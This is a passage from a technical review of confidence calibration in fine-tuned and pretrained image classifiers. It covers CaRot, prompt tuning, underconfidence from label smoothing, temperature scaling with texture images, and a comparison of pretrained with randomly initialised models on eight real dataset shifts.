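Simple methods can recover some of the calibration lost in fine-tuning. Fitting a temperature on ordinary images reduced the standard fine-tuned model's ECE on shifted images from 21.9% to 12.6%. WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the zero-shot model, reduced it to 12.1% and also raised accuracy on shifted images to 62.4%, about the same as CaRot's.

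CaRot did better than either repair, but it only brought ECE back to roughly the zero-shot level. With the larger ViT-L/14, its ECE was also close to the zero-shot model's, at 7.4% against 7.1%. With a ResNet-50 encoder, CaRot's ECE under shift was 17.1%, compared with 28.0% for standard fine-tuning and 9.6% for the zero-shot model. All these models started from CLIP weights. Roschewitz and colleagues include fine-tuned CLIP among the models they compare with randomly initialised networks on eight real dataset shifts.

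### A bound on calibration error under shift

CaRot comes with a theorem. For a problem with two classes, Oh and colleagues define the calibration error $\varepsilon$ as the average squared gap between a model's prediction and that of an ideal calibrated predictor. They then show that, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{ordinary}}+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}+\Delta+\text{a term that shrinks with more data}.$$

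Here $d$ is the number of features, $\Delta$ is the combined error of the best available model on both kinds of data, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after rescaling each feature to unit variance. $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero when some features are almost redundant, for instance when two of them nearly always rise and fall together. A model can then rely on either one with no visible difference in training, but it may go badly wrong if the two stop doing so on new data. The theorem therefore suggests that fine-tuning should aim for good calibration on ordinary data and features that are not redundant.

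The theorem is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee, because its assumptions are strong and its bound is too loose to constrain an actual model. It assumes that the prediction is a sum of separate functions of each feature, that each feature has the same distribution on ordinary and shifted data, and that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian. With every feature at unit variance, $\sigma_{\min}$ cannot exceed 1, so $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$, which is in the hundreds for CLIP, while the error on the left side of the bound can never exceed 1.

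CaRot pursues the two goals with two additions to FLYP's matching loss. A penalty pushes the columns of the image encoder's last weight matrix $W$ towards being orthogonal, which makes the features less redundant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}=\lVert W^{\top}W-I\rVert_F^2.$$

The other addition is self-distillation from a running-average teacher, as in DINOv2, but applied to the image-text matching predictions. Oh and colleagues tested the additions separately:

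| Additions to the matching loss | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 18.4% |
| Orthogonality penalty | 59.5% | 18.0% |
| Self-distillation | 62.3% | 7.7% |
| Both | 62.6% | 7.9% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from self-distillation. The orthogonality penalty, which follows from the less familiar term of the theorem, makes almost no difference on real images, although it helped small networks on synthetic data. Replacing self-distillation with ordinary label smoothing gave an ECE of 12.6%, so softer targets help, but targets that vary with the image help more. This agrees with Galil and colleagues' findings on distillation.

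### Training only the prompt or the last layer

Prompt tuning changes much less of the model because it keeps both encoders frozen and learns only a few vectors that replace words in the class descriptions. In the evaluation by Tu and colleagues, CLIP stayed well calibrated on ImageNet after prompt tuning with CoOp or PromptSRC.

Prompt-tuned models are calibrated differently on new classes than on the classes they were tuned on. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that they are underconfident on the tuned classes and overconfident on new ones. *M-PFT* (2026) describes the same pattern and attributes it to the text features, which drift from their original positions and crowd together. A single temperature cannot correct both the underconfidence and the overconfidence. The direction of the error also depends on the tuning method. *Bridging the Confidence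 Gap* (2026) reports that CoOp makes CLIP overconfident on new classes, while a variant called KgCoOp makes it underconfident on the tuned ones.

Some methods tune the prompt at test time without labels. The best-known one, TPT, makes CLIP more accurate but worsens its calibration. *D-TPT* (2025) adds a term to the tuning objective to prevent this, and reports 0.68 points higher accuracy and 1.10 points lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

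A linear probe is the other low-compute option, and it can be trained for calibration as well as accuracy. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features*, a benchmark from ICML 2026, compared losses for this purpose in 15 combinations of dataset and model, and found that none was best in every case. With CLIP features, any gains came from directly penalising the gap between confidence and accuracy. With DINOv2 features, the losses gave little reliable improvement over temperature scaling. Convolutional networks from the same domain as the target task did best with losses that reweight training examples by confidence or by the margin between classes.

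The benchmark has only fifteen combinations across several kinds of model, so each kind has only a few, and it does not separate the effect of the pretraining images from that of the objective. Its results do mean that comparing CLIP and DINOv2 with one fixed probe loss could favour one of them simply because the loss suits its features.

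## Heavily pretrained ImageNet models that are underconfident

Several heavily pretrained ImageNet classifiers are underconfident, whereas some CLIP models are overconfident before any correction. *Beyond Overconfidence*, by Achim Hekler, Lukas Kuhn and Florian Buettner, tested three such classifiers and found that they were right more often than their confidence implied. On moderately harder images, they made more mistakes but their calibration improved.

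### Six classifiers and their pretraining

Hekler and colleagues compared three newer models with three older ones. All six finished their training on ImageNet, but they differed in what came before:

| Model | Group | Type | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer | Convolutional | ImageNet-21k labels |
| BEiT-B/16 | Newer | Transformer | Filling in hidden patches, then labels, both on ImageNet-21k |
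| EVA-S/14 | Newer | Transformer | Filling in hidden patches on ImageNet-21k |
| ViT-B/16 | Older | Transformer | ImageNet-21k labels |
| Swin-S3-B | Older | Transformer | None |
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolutional | None |

The team fitted corrections on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest. They also tested under distribution shift, using 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet (19 kinds of corruption at five strengths), ImageNet-V2 and the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A.

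The grouping follows the models' age more than their pretraining, since ViT was pretrained on the same large collection as ConvNeXt. The paper's earlier subtitle, "Model Advances and Domain Shifts Redefine Calibration in Neural Networks", reflected this better. The paper still had that subtitle in April 2025, when the team released its model outputs as *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025). By June, "Foundation Models" had replaced "Model Advances and Domain Shifts". The June abstract calls ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT foundation models, while the body of the paper mostly calls them "current-generation". The abstract also omits the biomedical experiments, which are still in the paper.

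### How underconfident the newer models are

In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the newest models were among the best calibrated. Hekler and colleagues found the reverse on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. Across the six models, a lower error rate went with a higher ECE, whether ECE was computed with 15, 25 or 50 bins. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for ViT, so most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration came from the scale of its scores.

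The size of ConvNeXt's error is uncertain. Pinto and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-B also pretrained on ImageNet-21k and measured an ECE of only 2.9%, at 85.5% accuracy. The two teams may have used different weights or image sizes. Image size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because Pinto and colleagues' higher-resolution version had an ECE of 3.2%.

The direction of the error has more support. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a signed version of ECE and found that ViT-B/16 and a small Swin were underconfident on ImageNet, while two older convolutional networks were overconfident. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) found that a ConvNeXt and a ViT, both trained on ImageNet-21k labels, were slightly underconfident.

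### Better calibration with more mistakes

On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The newer models' ECE fell because their underconfidence offset part of the usual drift towards overconfidence, not because they became more accurate. In the invented example below, both models lose 10 points of accuracy and 4 points of average confidence under shift.

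| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident model, ordinary images | 86% | 77% | −9 points |
| Underconfident model, shifted images | 76% | 73% | −3 points |
| Calibrated model, ordinary images | 86% | 86% | 0 points |
| Calibrated model, shifted images | 76% | 82% | +6 points |

The shift had the same effect on both models. Their confidence fell by less than half as much as their accuracy, which moved each model 6 points towards overconfidence. As a result, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 9 points to 3 in the underconfident model and grew from 0 to 6 in the calibrated one.

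Whether this counts as robustness depends on what the user needs. The underconfident model does give more trustworthy probabilities on images about as hard as ImageNet-V2, but the benefit depends on the size of the shift. If the images got harder again by the same amount, the model would be 66% accurate with 69% confidence, and after one more step it would be 56% accurate with 65% confidence. Its ECE would fall to a minimum and then rise, and a user without labels for the new images could not tell whether it had passed that minimum.

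A fairer test first corrects every model's confidence on ordinary images, which removes the advantage of starting out underconfident, and then compares the models under shift. Hekler and colleagues report that after this correction the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift. This is better evidence of robustness than the falling ECE before correction, although the newer models' higher accuracy probably explains part of the difference.

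### When temperature scaling backfires

Temperature scaling that corrects underconfidence on ordinary images can worsen calibration on shifted ones. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence. In the example, suppose this adds 9 points of confidence on both kinds of image. The model is then calibrated on ordinary images, but on shifted ones its confidence is 82% and its accuracy 76%, so 3 points of underconfidence have become 6 points of overconfidence. An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence, and that is still the right direction for the correction when the images get harder.

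Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 points at the highest corruption strength and also worsened its calibration on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift. Recalibration helped ResNet and ViT more consistently on both naturally shifted sets. More flexible corrections, which fit a curve relating confidence to accuracy, did best on ordinary ImageNet images but lost their advantage as the shift grew. For ViT at the highest corruption strength, they did worse than temperature scaling.

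None of the corrections changed Swin's calibration much, with or without shift. One possible reason is that a model can be underconfident on some classes and overconfident on others, which a single temperature cannot fix. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) measured calibration for each class and found that transformers were underconfident on most but not all ImageNet classes. Temperature scaling changed these class-level errors only slightly.

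A fitted temperature below 1 is a useful warning that the model was underconfident on the calibration set and that temperature scaling will raise its confidence. If a system sends every case below a fixed confidence to a person, underconfidence leads to extra reviews, whereas overconfidence lets mistakes through. A user who expects harder images than those in the calibration set may therefore be safer without temperature scaling.

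### Pretraining or softened labels

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, and training methods such as augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence. They did not try to separate their effects, which they say would take large-scale training experiments.

Pinto and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of pretraining, by comparing ConvNeXt and Swin models with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. ImageNet-Sketch, in the last column, contains drawings of the ImageNet classes.

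| Model | ImageNet-21k pretraining | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet-V2 | ECE, ImageNet-A | ECE, ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 3.3% | 5.6% | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Swin-B | No | 5.1% | 5.3% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| Swin-B | Yes | 8.5% | 5.1% | 8.6% | 7.5% |

Pretraining made Swin's calibration worse on ordinary images and much better on hard ones. Both results are consistent with pretraining making the models more accurate without changing their average confidence much. On ImageNet-A, it raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 35.8% to 52.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, as is likely on such hard images, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 58% without pretraining and 61% with it. The same calculation for Swin gives 55% and 58%. The calibration gain on hard images therefore came mostly from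 higher accuracy.

On ordinary images, pretraining raised accuracy by less than 2 points for both models, which is too little to produce a 9-point gap unless confidence also fell. Swin's ECE was already 5.1% without the extra pretraining, so the extra pretraining probably didn't cause most of its miscalibration.

Two other comparisons suggest that heavy pretraining is neither necessary nor sufficient for underconfidence. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) tested compact transformers designed to work without extra pretraining data. On CIFAR-10, one had an ECE of 7.9%, against 2.7% for a ResNet-50 of similar accuracy, and the transformers' accuracy was higher than their confidence in most bins. Vishniakov and colleagues found that CLIP versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B were overconfident, although they were trained on 400 million image-caption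 pairs.

The CLIP result also counts against the purely architectural cause that Kim and colleagues proposed. They changed images in small, equal steps and found that a transformer's features moved along a curve, while a convolutional network's moved in nearly a straight line. In their account, the curved path makes the transformer hard to fool even though a boundary with another class is close by, and that closeness explains the low confidence. This may describe part of what happens inside a transformer, but it doesn't explain why ConvNeXt, which has no attention layers, is also underconfident, or why CLIP's ViT is overconfident.

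The training recipe is a stronger candidate, because many ImageNet recipes soften the labels. As *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2020) explains, label smoothing moves a share $\alpha$ of the target probability, often 0.1, from the true class to a uniform spread over all $K$ classes. Mixup and CutMix soften the labels too. If $p$ is the true probability that the model's answer is right, a model that has learned smoothed targets perfectly will state a confidence of

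$$c=(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a model that is 86.2% accurate would have a mean confidence of about 77.6%, which is 8.6 points too low. ConvNeXt's ECE of 9.4% is close to this gap. The match is only suggestive, because real networks also memorise training images, which raises their confidence.

Experiments on older networks confirm that softened labels lower confidence. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that mixing images without their labels did not give the same calibration benefit. *CutMix* (2019) reported that it made an ImageNet ResNet-50 much less overconfident. Lowering confidence in the same way would make a model underconfident if it was not already overconfident.

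The training recipe can also change which of two architectures is better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues found ViT-B/16 better calibrated than ConvNeXt-B, while Vishniakov and colleagues found it worse. Both ViTs shared a design and were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Vishniakov and colleagues used the DeiT III version, which has a newer recipe. In preliminary tests, they also found that models pretrained without labels behaved much like those pretrained with labels, possibly because all finished with supervised training on ImageNet. This final stage may matter more for confidence than the pretraining objective.

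Softened labels probably cause most of the underconfidence, and pretraining probably adds to it by raising accuracy and perhaps by limiting memorisation. None of these studies tested this directly by training one architecture with and without large-scale pretraining and, in each case, with and without softened labels.

### Effects on error ranking

Temperature scaling can largely correct a proportional drop in all confidence scores, but label smoothing also makes those scores worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT on ImageNet from random weights, without mixup or CutMix, and varied only the amount of label smoothing. More smoothing made the ranking worse, even where it improved accuracy. When only 1% of accepted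 predictions could be wrong, the models trained with label smoothing could accept almost no images.

The cause lies in how the training loss acts on the largest score. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing changes the gradient on that score by

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\frac{1}{K}\Bigr).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, this is about +0.1 for a correct prediction and −0.0001 for a wrong one. Because training moves against the gradient, label smoothing pushes the top score down when the model is right and has almost no effect when it is wrong, so correct answers lose confidence relative to mistakes. Xia and colleagues note that many of the models whose confidence ranked predictions poorly in the survey by Galil and colleagues had used label smoothing, and suggest it as one possible cause.

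Pretraining seems to have the opposite effect. Pinto and colleagues measured error ranking with a score that is 0 for random ordering and 100 for perfect ordering. ImageNet-21k pretraining raised it by 2 to 5 points for both ConvNeXt sizes and for Swin on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Their ImageNet-R results are harder to believe. Several models have clearly negative scores there, meaning they tend to be more confident when wrong than when right, but an ECE of only about 3%. If accuracy closely matches confidence in every bin, more confident answers must be right more often, so the two results conflict unless nearly all predictions have the same confidence.

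### Biomedical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets, starting from ImageNet weights. The datasets were 780 breast ultrasound images, more than 5,500 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. They first trained only a new last layer, then the whole network with lower learning rates for the early layers.

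The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets, in both generations of models (ResNet against ViT, and ConvNeXt against BEiT). Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they pick up local patterns at several scales, but they did not test this. Pretraining on more data evidently did not guarantee better calibration here. If the team started from the same weights as in its ImageNet tests, ResNet was pretrained on ImageNet alone, whereas BEiT and ViT were also pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

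The link between accuracy and underconfidence disappeared too. When the team corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's accuracy and ECE deteriorated least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE overall. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the falling ECE seen on ImageNet comes from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than architecture.

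Their experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the final training recipe, because fine-tuning on medical images changed both the kind of image and the way the models finished training. Their description of the fine-tuning mentions neither label smoothing nor mixup. If they used neither, the underconfidence may have disappeared because the models were no longer trained on softened labels.

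Recalibration worked about as well on the skin images as on ImageNet but less well on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods, whereas more flexible methods had done best on ImageNet. A shortage of calibration images could explain this reversal on the breast dataset, where only part of the 780 images was available for fitting. The retinal scans outnumber the ImageNet validation images, so a shortage can't explain the reversal there.

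## Pretrained against randomly initialised classifiers on eight real dataset shifts

Hekler and colleagues compared only classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, so they could not measure how a network without pretraining would have done on the same medical images. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, some from pretrained weights and some from scratch, and tested them on images from other hospitals, scanners, places and populations. Their study is the most direct modern successor to the 2019 experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, which did not test under distribution shift. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted images. On several tasks, though, the fine-tuned models were also far more accurate, which explains much of the difference in calibration.

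### Eight tasks and two groups of models

Many earlier studies of calibration under shift relied on artificial distortions like those in ImageNet-C. Their results do not always hold for real changes in the data, so the team chose shifts that arise in practice.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Kinds of animal | 17 | Subtypes of the same animals, absent from training |
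| Entity30 | Objects and living things | 30 | Subtypes absent from training |
| DomainNet | Everyday objects in photographs | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |
| iCam | Animals caught by wildlife cameras | 182 | New camera locations |
| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Five other scanners and another image format |
| CXR | Healthy or diseased chest X-rays | 2 | A different hospital |
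| RETINA | Grade of diabetic eye disease | 5 | Photographs from India and France |
| CameLyon | Tumour in tissue slides | 2 | Two other hospitals, with different staining |

In DomainNet, iCam, CXR and RETINA, the shift also changes how common each class is, which can worsen calibration even if the model recognises visual features as well as before. By Bayes' rule, an X-ray that justifies 80% confidence in disease where 20% of patients are ill justifies only 46% where 5% are ill. Pretraining on more images cannot provide the rate of disease at a new hospital.

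The team trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, EfficientNet, MobileNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-Base from scratch. They also fine-tuned the pretrained models DINOv2, CLIP, MAE (a masked-reconstruction encoder) and SigLIP (a relative of CLIP that scores each image-text pair separately). For the four medical tasks, they added BioMedCLIP, which was pretrained on 15 million biomedical image-text pairs.

The study trained each architecture and encoder with five losses. Six architectures on eight tasks therefore make 240 models, and the four or five encoders make another 180, for the full total of 420. Each combination was therefore trained only once, so the study can't show how much calibration varies between repeated runs.

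### Training losses and calibrators

One of the five losses is ordinary cross-entropy, which is the NLL on the training labels. The others are meant to limit overconfidence. Label smoothing here moved 5% of the target probability away from the true class. Entropy regularisation rewards predictions that spread their probability, by subtracting a share of their entropy $H(p)$ from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER}}=-\log p_y-\alpha H(p),\qquad \alpha=0.1,$$

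where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true class. Focal loss instead reduces the weight of images that the model already classifies well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y.$$

With $\gamma=3$, an image whose true class has a predicted probability of 0.5 keeps an eighth of its usual weight, and at 0.9 it keeps a thousandth, so training gains little from raising a confidence of 0.9 to 0.99. The fifth loss combines entropy regularisation with label smoothing. The team set the strength of both using only unshifted images, since a user would not have the shifted ones in advance.

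After training, they compared the raw probabilities with probabilities corrected by several methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. A variant, IROVaTS, fits one such curve per class and combines them with a form of temperature scaling. It can change the predicted class, and it tended to lower accuracy.

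Energy-based calibration, from *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024), gives each image its own temperature. It summarises an image's scores in one number, the energy $F(\mathbf{z})=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and then adjusts the ordinary fitted temperature $T_0$:

$$T(\mathbf{z})=T_0-\theta_1P_1(F)+\theta_2P_2(F).$$

$P_1$ is the density of energies among images that the model classified correctly, and $P_2$ is the density among its mistakes and a set of unrelated images. An image whose energy is typical of mistakes gets a higher temperature and so a lower confidence. The method fits $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ on the calibration and unrelated images together.

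### Calibrating with unrelated images

Roschewitz and colleagues suspected that the good results of energy-based calibration might come from the unrelated images rather than the energy formula. They therefore added unrelated images to the calibration set for the simpler methods too. They used photographs of textures, which belong to none of the classes, and assigned each one an equal probability for every class. Then they fitted the temperature or the isotonic curve in the usual way.

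For models trained from scratch, this improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets, whichever loss they were trained with. When all the methods used the textures, their results did not differ significantly. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based calibration and gave the most consistent results.

The mathematics of temperature scaling suggests a simple reason why pictures of textures would help with mammograms. The equal probabilities assigned to a texture are what an infinitely high temperature would produce, so adding textures can only raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. Suppose a two-class model has the same gap between its scores on all images and is right on 90 of 100 calibration images. Temperature scaling sets its confidence to 0.90. Adding ten textures, each with a target of 0.5, lowers this to $(90+5)/110$,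 or about 0.86. If accuracy falls to 80% on shifted images and confidence stays the same, the model is overconfident by about 6 points instead of 10, but it is now underconfident by about 4 points on ordinary images.

The experiments fit this account. The benefit did not depend on how closely the textures resembled the task's images, and it often came with worse calibration on ordinary images. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports a similar trade-off, in which models that started out underconfident looked better calibrated under moderate shift.

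The number of textures therefore matters. The team used one texture for every ten calibration images, because for most methods and datasets no other ratio they tried was better on both ordinary and shifted images. They chose this ratio using the shifted test results, which a user facing an unknown shift would not have, so the method's reported results are probably slightly too good.

Other methods try to anticipate the shift. Tomani and colleagues (2021), in *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, found that networks stay overconfident under shift even after standard recalibration, and proposed altering the calibration images before fitting the correction. This works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the changes that occur in use. Density-aware calibration adjusts each image's temperature according to how far its features lie from those of known images.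 In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, it helped substantially on EMBED, made some corrections worse on CameLyon, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and CXR.

### Lower calibration error and much higher accuracy

Roschewitz and colleagues compared fine-tuned foundation models with the average model trained from scratch with cross-entropy and then corrected with energy-based calibration, a demanding baseline under shift. They report that the foundation models had better Brier scores and lower ECE, regardless of the calibrator.

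Roschewitz and colleagues present these results as scatter plots, so the values below are approximate ranges for the shifted test images. The accuracies are balanced, so each class counts equally however rare it is. The Brier scores cover single models and ensembles, with and without recalibration.

| Dataset | Accuracy, from scratch | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Brier, from scratch | Brier, fine-tuned |
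|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 38–39% | 78–82% | 0.70–1.05 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Entity30 | 38% | 63–66% | 0.70–1.00 | 0.44–0.56 |
| DomainNet | 14–17% | 33–38% | 0.90–1.40 | 0.70–1.00 |
| iCam | 9–12% | 26–34% | 0.65–0.95 | 0.40–0.55 |
| RETINA | 28–34% | 50–53% | 0.55–0.70 | 0.44–0.50 |
| CameLyon | 91–92% | 92–95% | 0.11–0.17 | 0.08–0.13 |
| EMBED | 65–68% | 69–72% | 0.40–0.43 | 0.36–0.39 |
| CXR | 54–64% | 55–70% | 0.34–0.37 | 0.33–0.36 |

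On Living17, fine-tuned models were right about twice as often as randomly initialised ones. That difference in accuracy would greatly lower the Brier score even if both groups were perfectly calibrated. A classifier whose confidence on every image equals its overall accuracy, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 16 classes, has a Brier score of 0.82 at 39% accuracy and 0.36 at 80%. The real models show a drop of about this size, so the Brier scores on Living17 are not evidence that pretraining improved calibration itself.

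ECE partly follows accuracy too. With pretraining, it seems to have fallen roughly in proportion to the error rate on both Living17 and Entity30. On shifted Living17 images, models trained from scratch had an error rate of about 61% and ECE from about 0.10 to 0.50, while fine-tuned models had an error rate of about 20% and ECE from 0.04 to 0.14. The highest ECE was thus around 80% of the error rate without pretraining and 70% with it, and the lowest was between 15% and 20% of the error rate in both groups. On Entity30, ECE fell from 0.10–0.40 to 0.05–0.20 as the error rate fell from 62% to about 35%.

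CameLyon and EMBED are better tests of whether pretraining improves calibration beyond its effect on accuracy, because accuracy changed much less on them. On CameLyon, fine-tuning from pretrained weights cut the error rate by about a fifth, while ECE in the ensemble experiments fell by nearly half, from 0.03–0.08 to 0.015–0.045. On EMBED, the error rate fell by about a tenth and ECE by about a third. These estimates are rough, partly because ECE uses ordinary rather than balanced accuracy and because the CameLyon ranges overlap more when all the losses and calibrators are included, but they suggest that pretraining improved calibration by more than the accuracy gain explains. Chest X-rays showed hardly any such improvement, with ECE of about 0.06–0.10 from scratch and 0.05–0.10 with pretraining.

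The team calls the advantage of fine-tuned models significant, but their tests compare losses and calibrators among the models trained from scratch. They did not test the difference between pretrained and random starting weights for statistical significance.

If pretraining lowers ECE mostly by raising accuracy, it will do little for calibration on a new task where accuracy barely improves.

These results are consistent with Oh and colleagues' finding that standard fine-tuning tripled CLIP's ECE under shift. Oh and colleagues compared fine-tuned CLIP with zero-shot CLIP, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared fine-tuned encoders with networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning can worsen CLIP's calibration and still leave it better calibrated than a network without pretraining.

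### Familiar subjects in the pretraining data

Another likely cause of the large gains on Living17 and Entity30 is that pretraining covered the subtypes in the shifted test sets. Both datasets group ImageNet photographs into broader classes. A network trained from scratch is not trained on the test subtypes, but the masked-reconstruction encoder of He and colleagues learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs that include them. The training images of DINOv2 and CLIP probably show many of the same animals and objects.

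The medical tasks are less open to this objection, and pretraining raised accuracy less on most of them. In *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, Mohta and Raffel had already questioned how general the 2019 result was, finding that pretraining improves calibration less when the pretraining images come from a different domain than the target task. The chest X-ray result fits that finding, but the result on CameLyon, which contains images of stained tissue, fits it less well.

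The medical averages also include BioMedCLIP, the only specialist encoder. Roschewitz and colleagues average over all the encoders for each task, so their results do not show whether pretraining on specialist images helped, or which of self-distillation, image-text matching and masked reconstruction gives the best calibration. An average can also hide an encoder that did no better than training from scratch.

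### The check on model size

The fine-tuned encoders were mostly larger than the networks trained from scratch, which might have affected their calibration. To check, Roschewitz and colleagues compared from-scratch models of 5 million to 86 million parameters with a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder. Calibration tended to get worse as the from-scratch models grew. DINOv2 was better calibrated than the largest of them, a ViT-Base, which is the same type and size of transformer. The team concludes that the improvement comes from pretraining, not size.

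Model size is unlikely to explain the result. Among models without pretraining, the bigger ones did worse, so size would have counted against the foundation models. Both models in the pair are ViT-Base, so a difference between transformers and convolutional networks can't explain the result either.

However, the check does not separate calibration from accuracy. Vision transformers are hard to train from random weights, as He and colleagues found on ImageNet, and Living17 and RETINA each have fewer than 40,000 training images. The pair may therefore differ in accuracy even more than the two groups do on average. Comparing models at equal accuracy would help, for instance by fine-tuning DINOv2 on fewer labelled images until its accuracy falls to that of the best network trained from scratch.

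The matched pair also exaggerates how much pretraining would improve calibration in practice. Large models calibrate worst without pretraining, so a user training from scratch on a small dataset would more sensibly choose a small convolutional network than a ViT-Base. The pair tests only DINOv2, so it supports no conclusion about CLIP, SigLIP or masked reconstruction.

Training length remains a possible explanation, as it was for the 2019 result. The paper does not report how many passes each group made over the task's images. The team kept each model's version with the highest balanced accuracy on held-out data, but a model can become overconfident before its accuracy peaks.

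### What recalibration still adds

Pretrained models still needed correction after fine-tuning. Temperature scaling with textures and energy-based calibration both clearly improved on their raw probabilities under shift, as they also did for other models. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best average of ordinary and shifted calibration on six of the eight datasets.

Users who cannot recalibrate after training can choose a different loss. Among models trained from scratch and not recalibrated, combining entropy regularisation with label smoothing gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as reliable alone. With fine-tuned models, the combination was again best under shift on six datasets, but it often worsened calibration on unshifted images.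 Once a calibrator had been fitted, the choice of loss made no consistent difference.

Entropy regularisation and label smoothing both lower confidence, as textures do, so they unsurprisingly involve the same trade-off. A user has to decide which images matter more. Extra underconfidence doesn't benefit a hospital that will run the model on the same scanner it used to collect the calibration set, but it may be worth accepting for a company selling one model to many hospitals.

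Label smoothing may also have a drawback that ECE and the Brier score do not isolate. Xia and colleagues found that it makes confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. Roschewitz and colleagues did not measure this ranking separately, so their recommendation to use the combined loss needs checking before anyone relies on it to send doubtful cases to a person. They also did not test detection of unknown objects, although the texture images resemble a small version of that problem. Kim and Kwon found in their own experiments that energy-based calibration lowered confidence on images of unknown classes and in most cases detected them better than other calibrators did.

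A related approach changes the fine-tuning itself. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* notes that fine-tuned models can be much more accurate than models trained from scratch but still poorly calibrated. Its method favours weights that give uncertain predictions on inputs meaningfully different from the training data. The paper reports that this improves calibration, selective prediction and the detection of unfamiliar classes. Unlike a single temperature, such training can in principle lower confidence on unfamiliar images without lowering it everywhere.

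### Ensembles of fine-tuned models

The best results came from combining pretraining with ensembling. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles by averaging the probabilities from random groups of three models they had already trained. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, with or without pretraining and whichever calibrator they used. Ensembles of fine-tuned models were much better calibrated overall than ensembles of models trained from scratch.

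Earlier studies disagreed about whether to calibrate the individual members or the finished ensemble. Here, applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images, while applying it once after averaging gave lower ECE on unshifted images in five of the eight datasets.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence when its models disagree. If two models give a class a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. An ensemble of calibrated models is therefore often underconfident on ordinary images. Disagreement tends to grow on unfamiliar images, where lower confidence is appropriate. Fitting a temperature on ordinary images afterwards removes the underconfidence, but also some of the protection against overconfidence under dataset shift.

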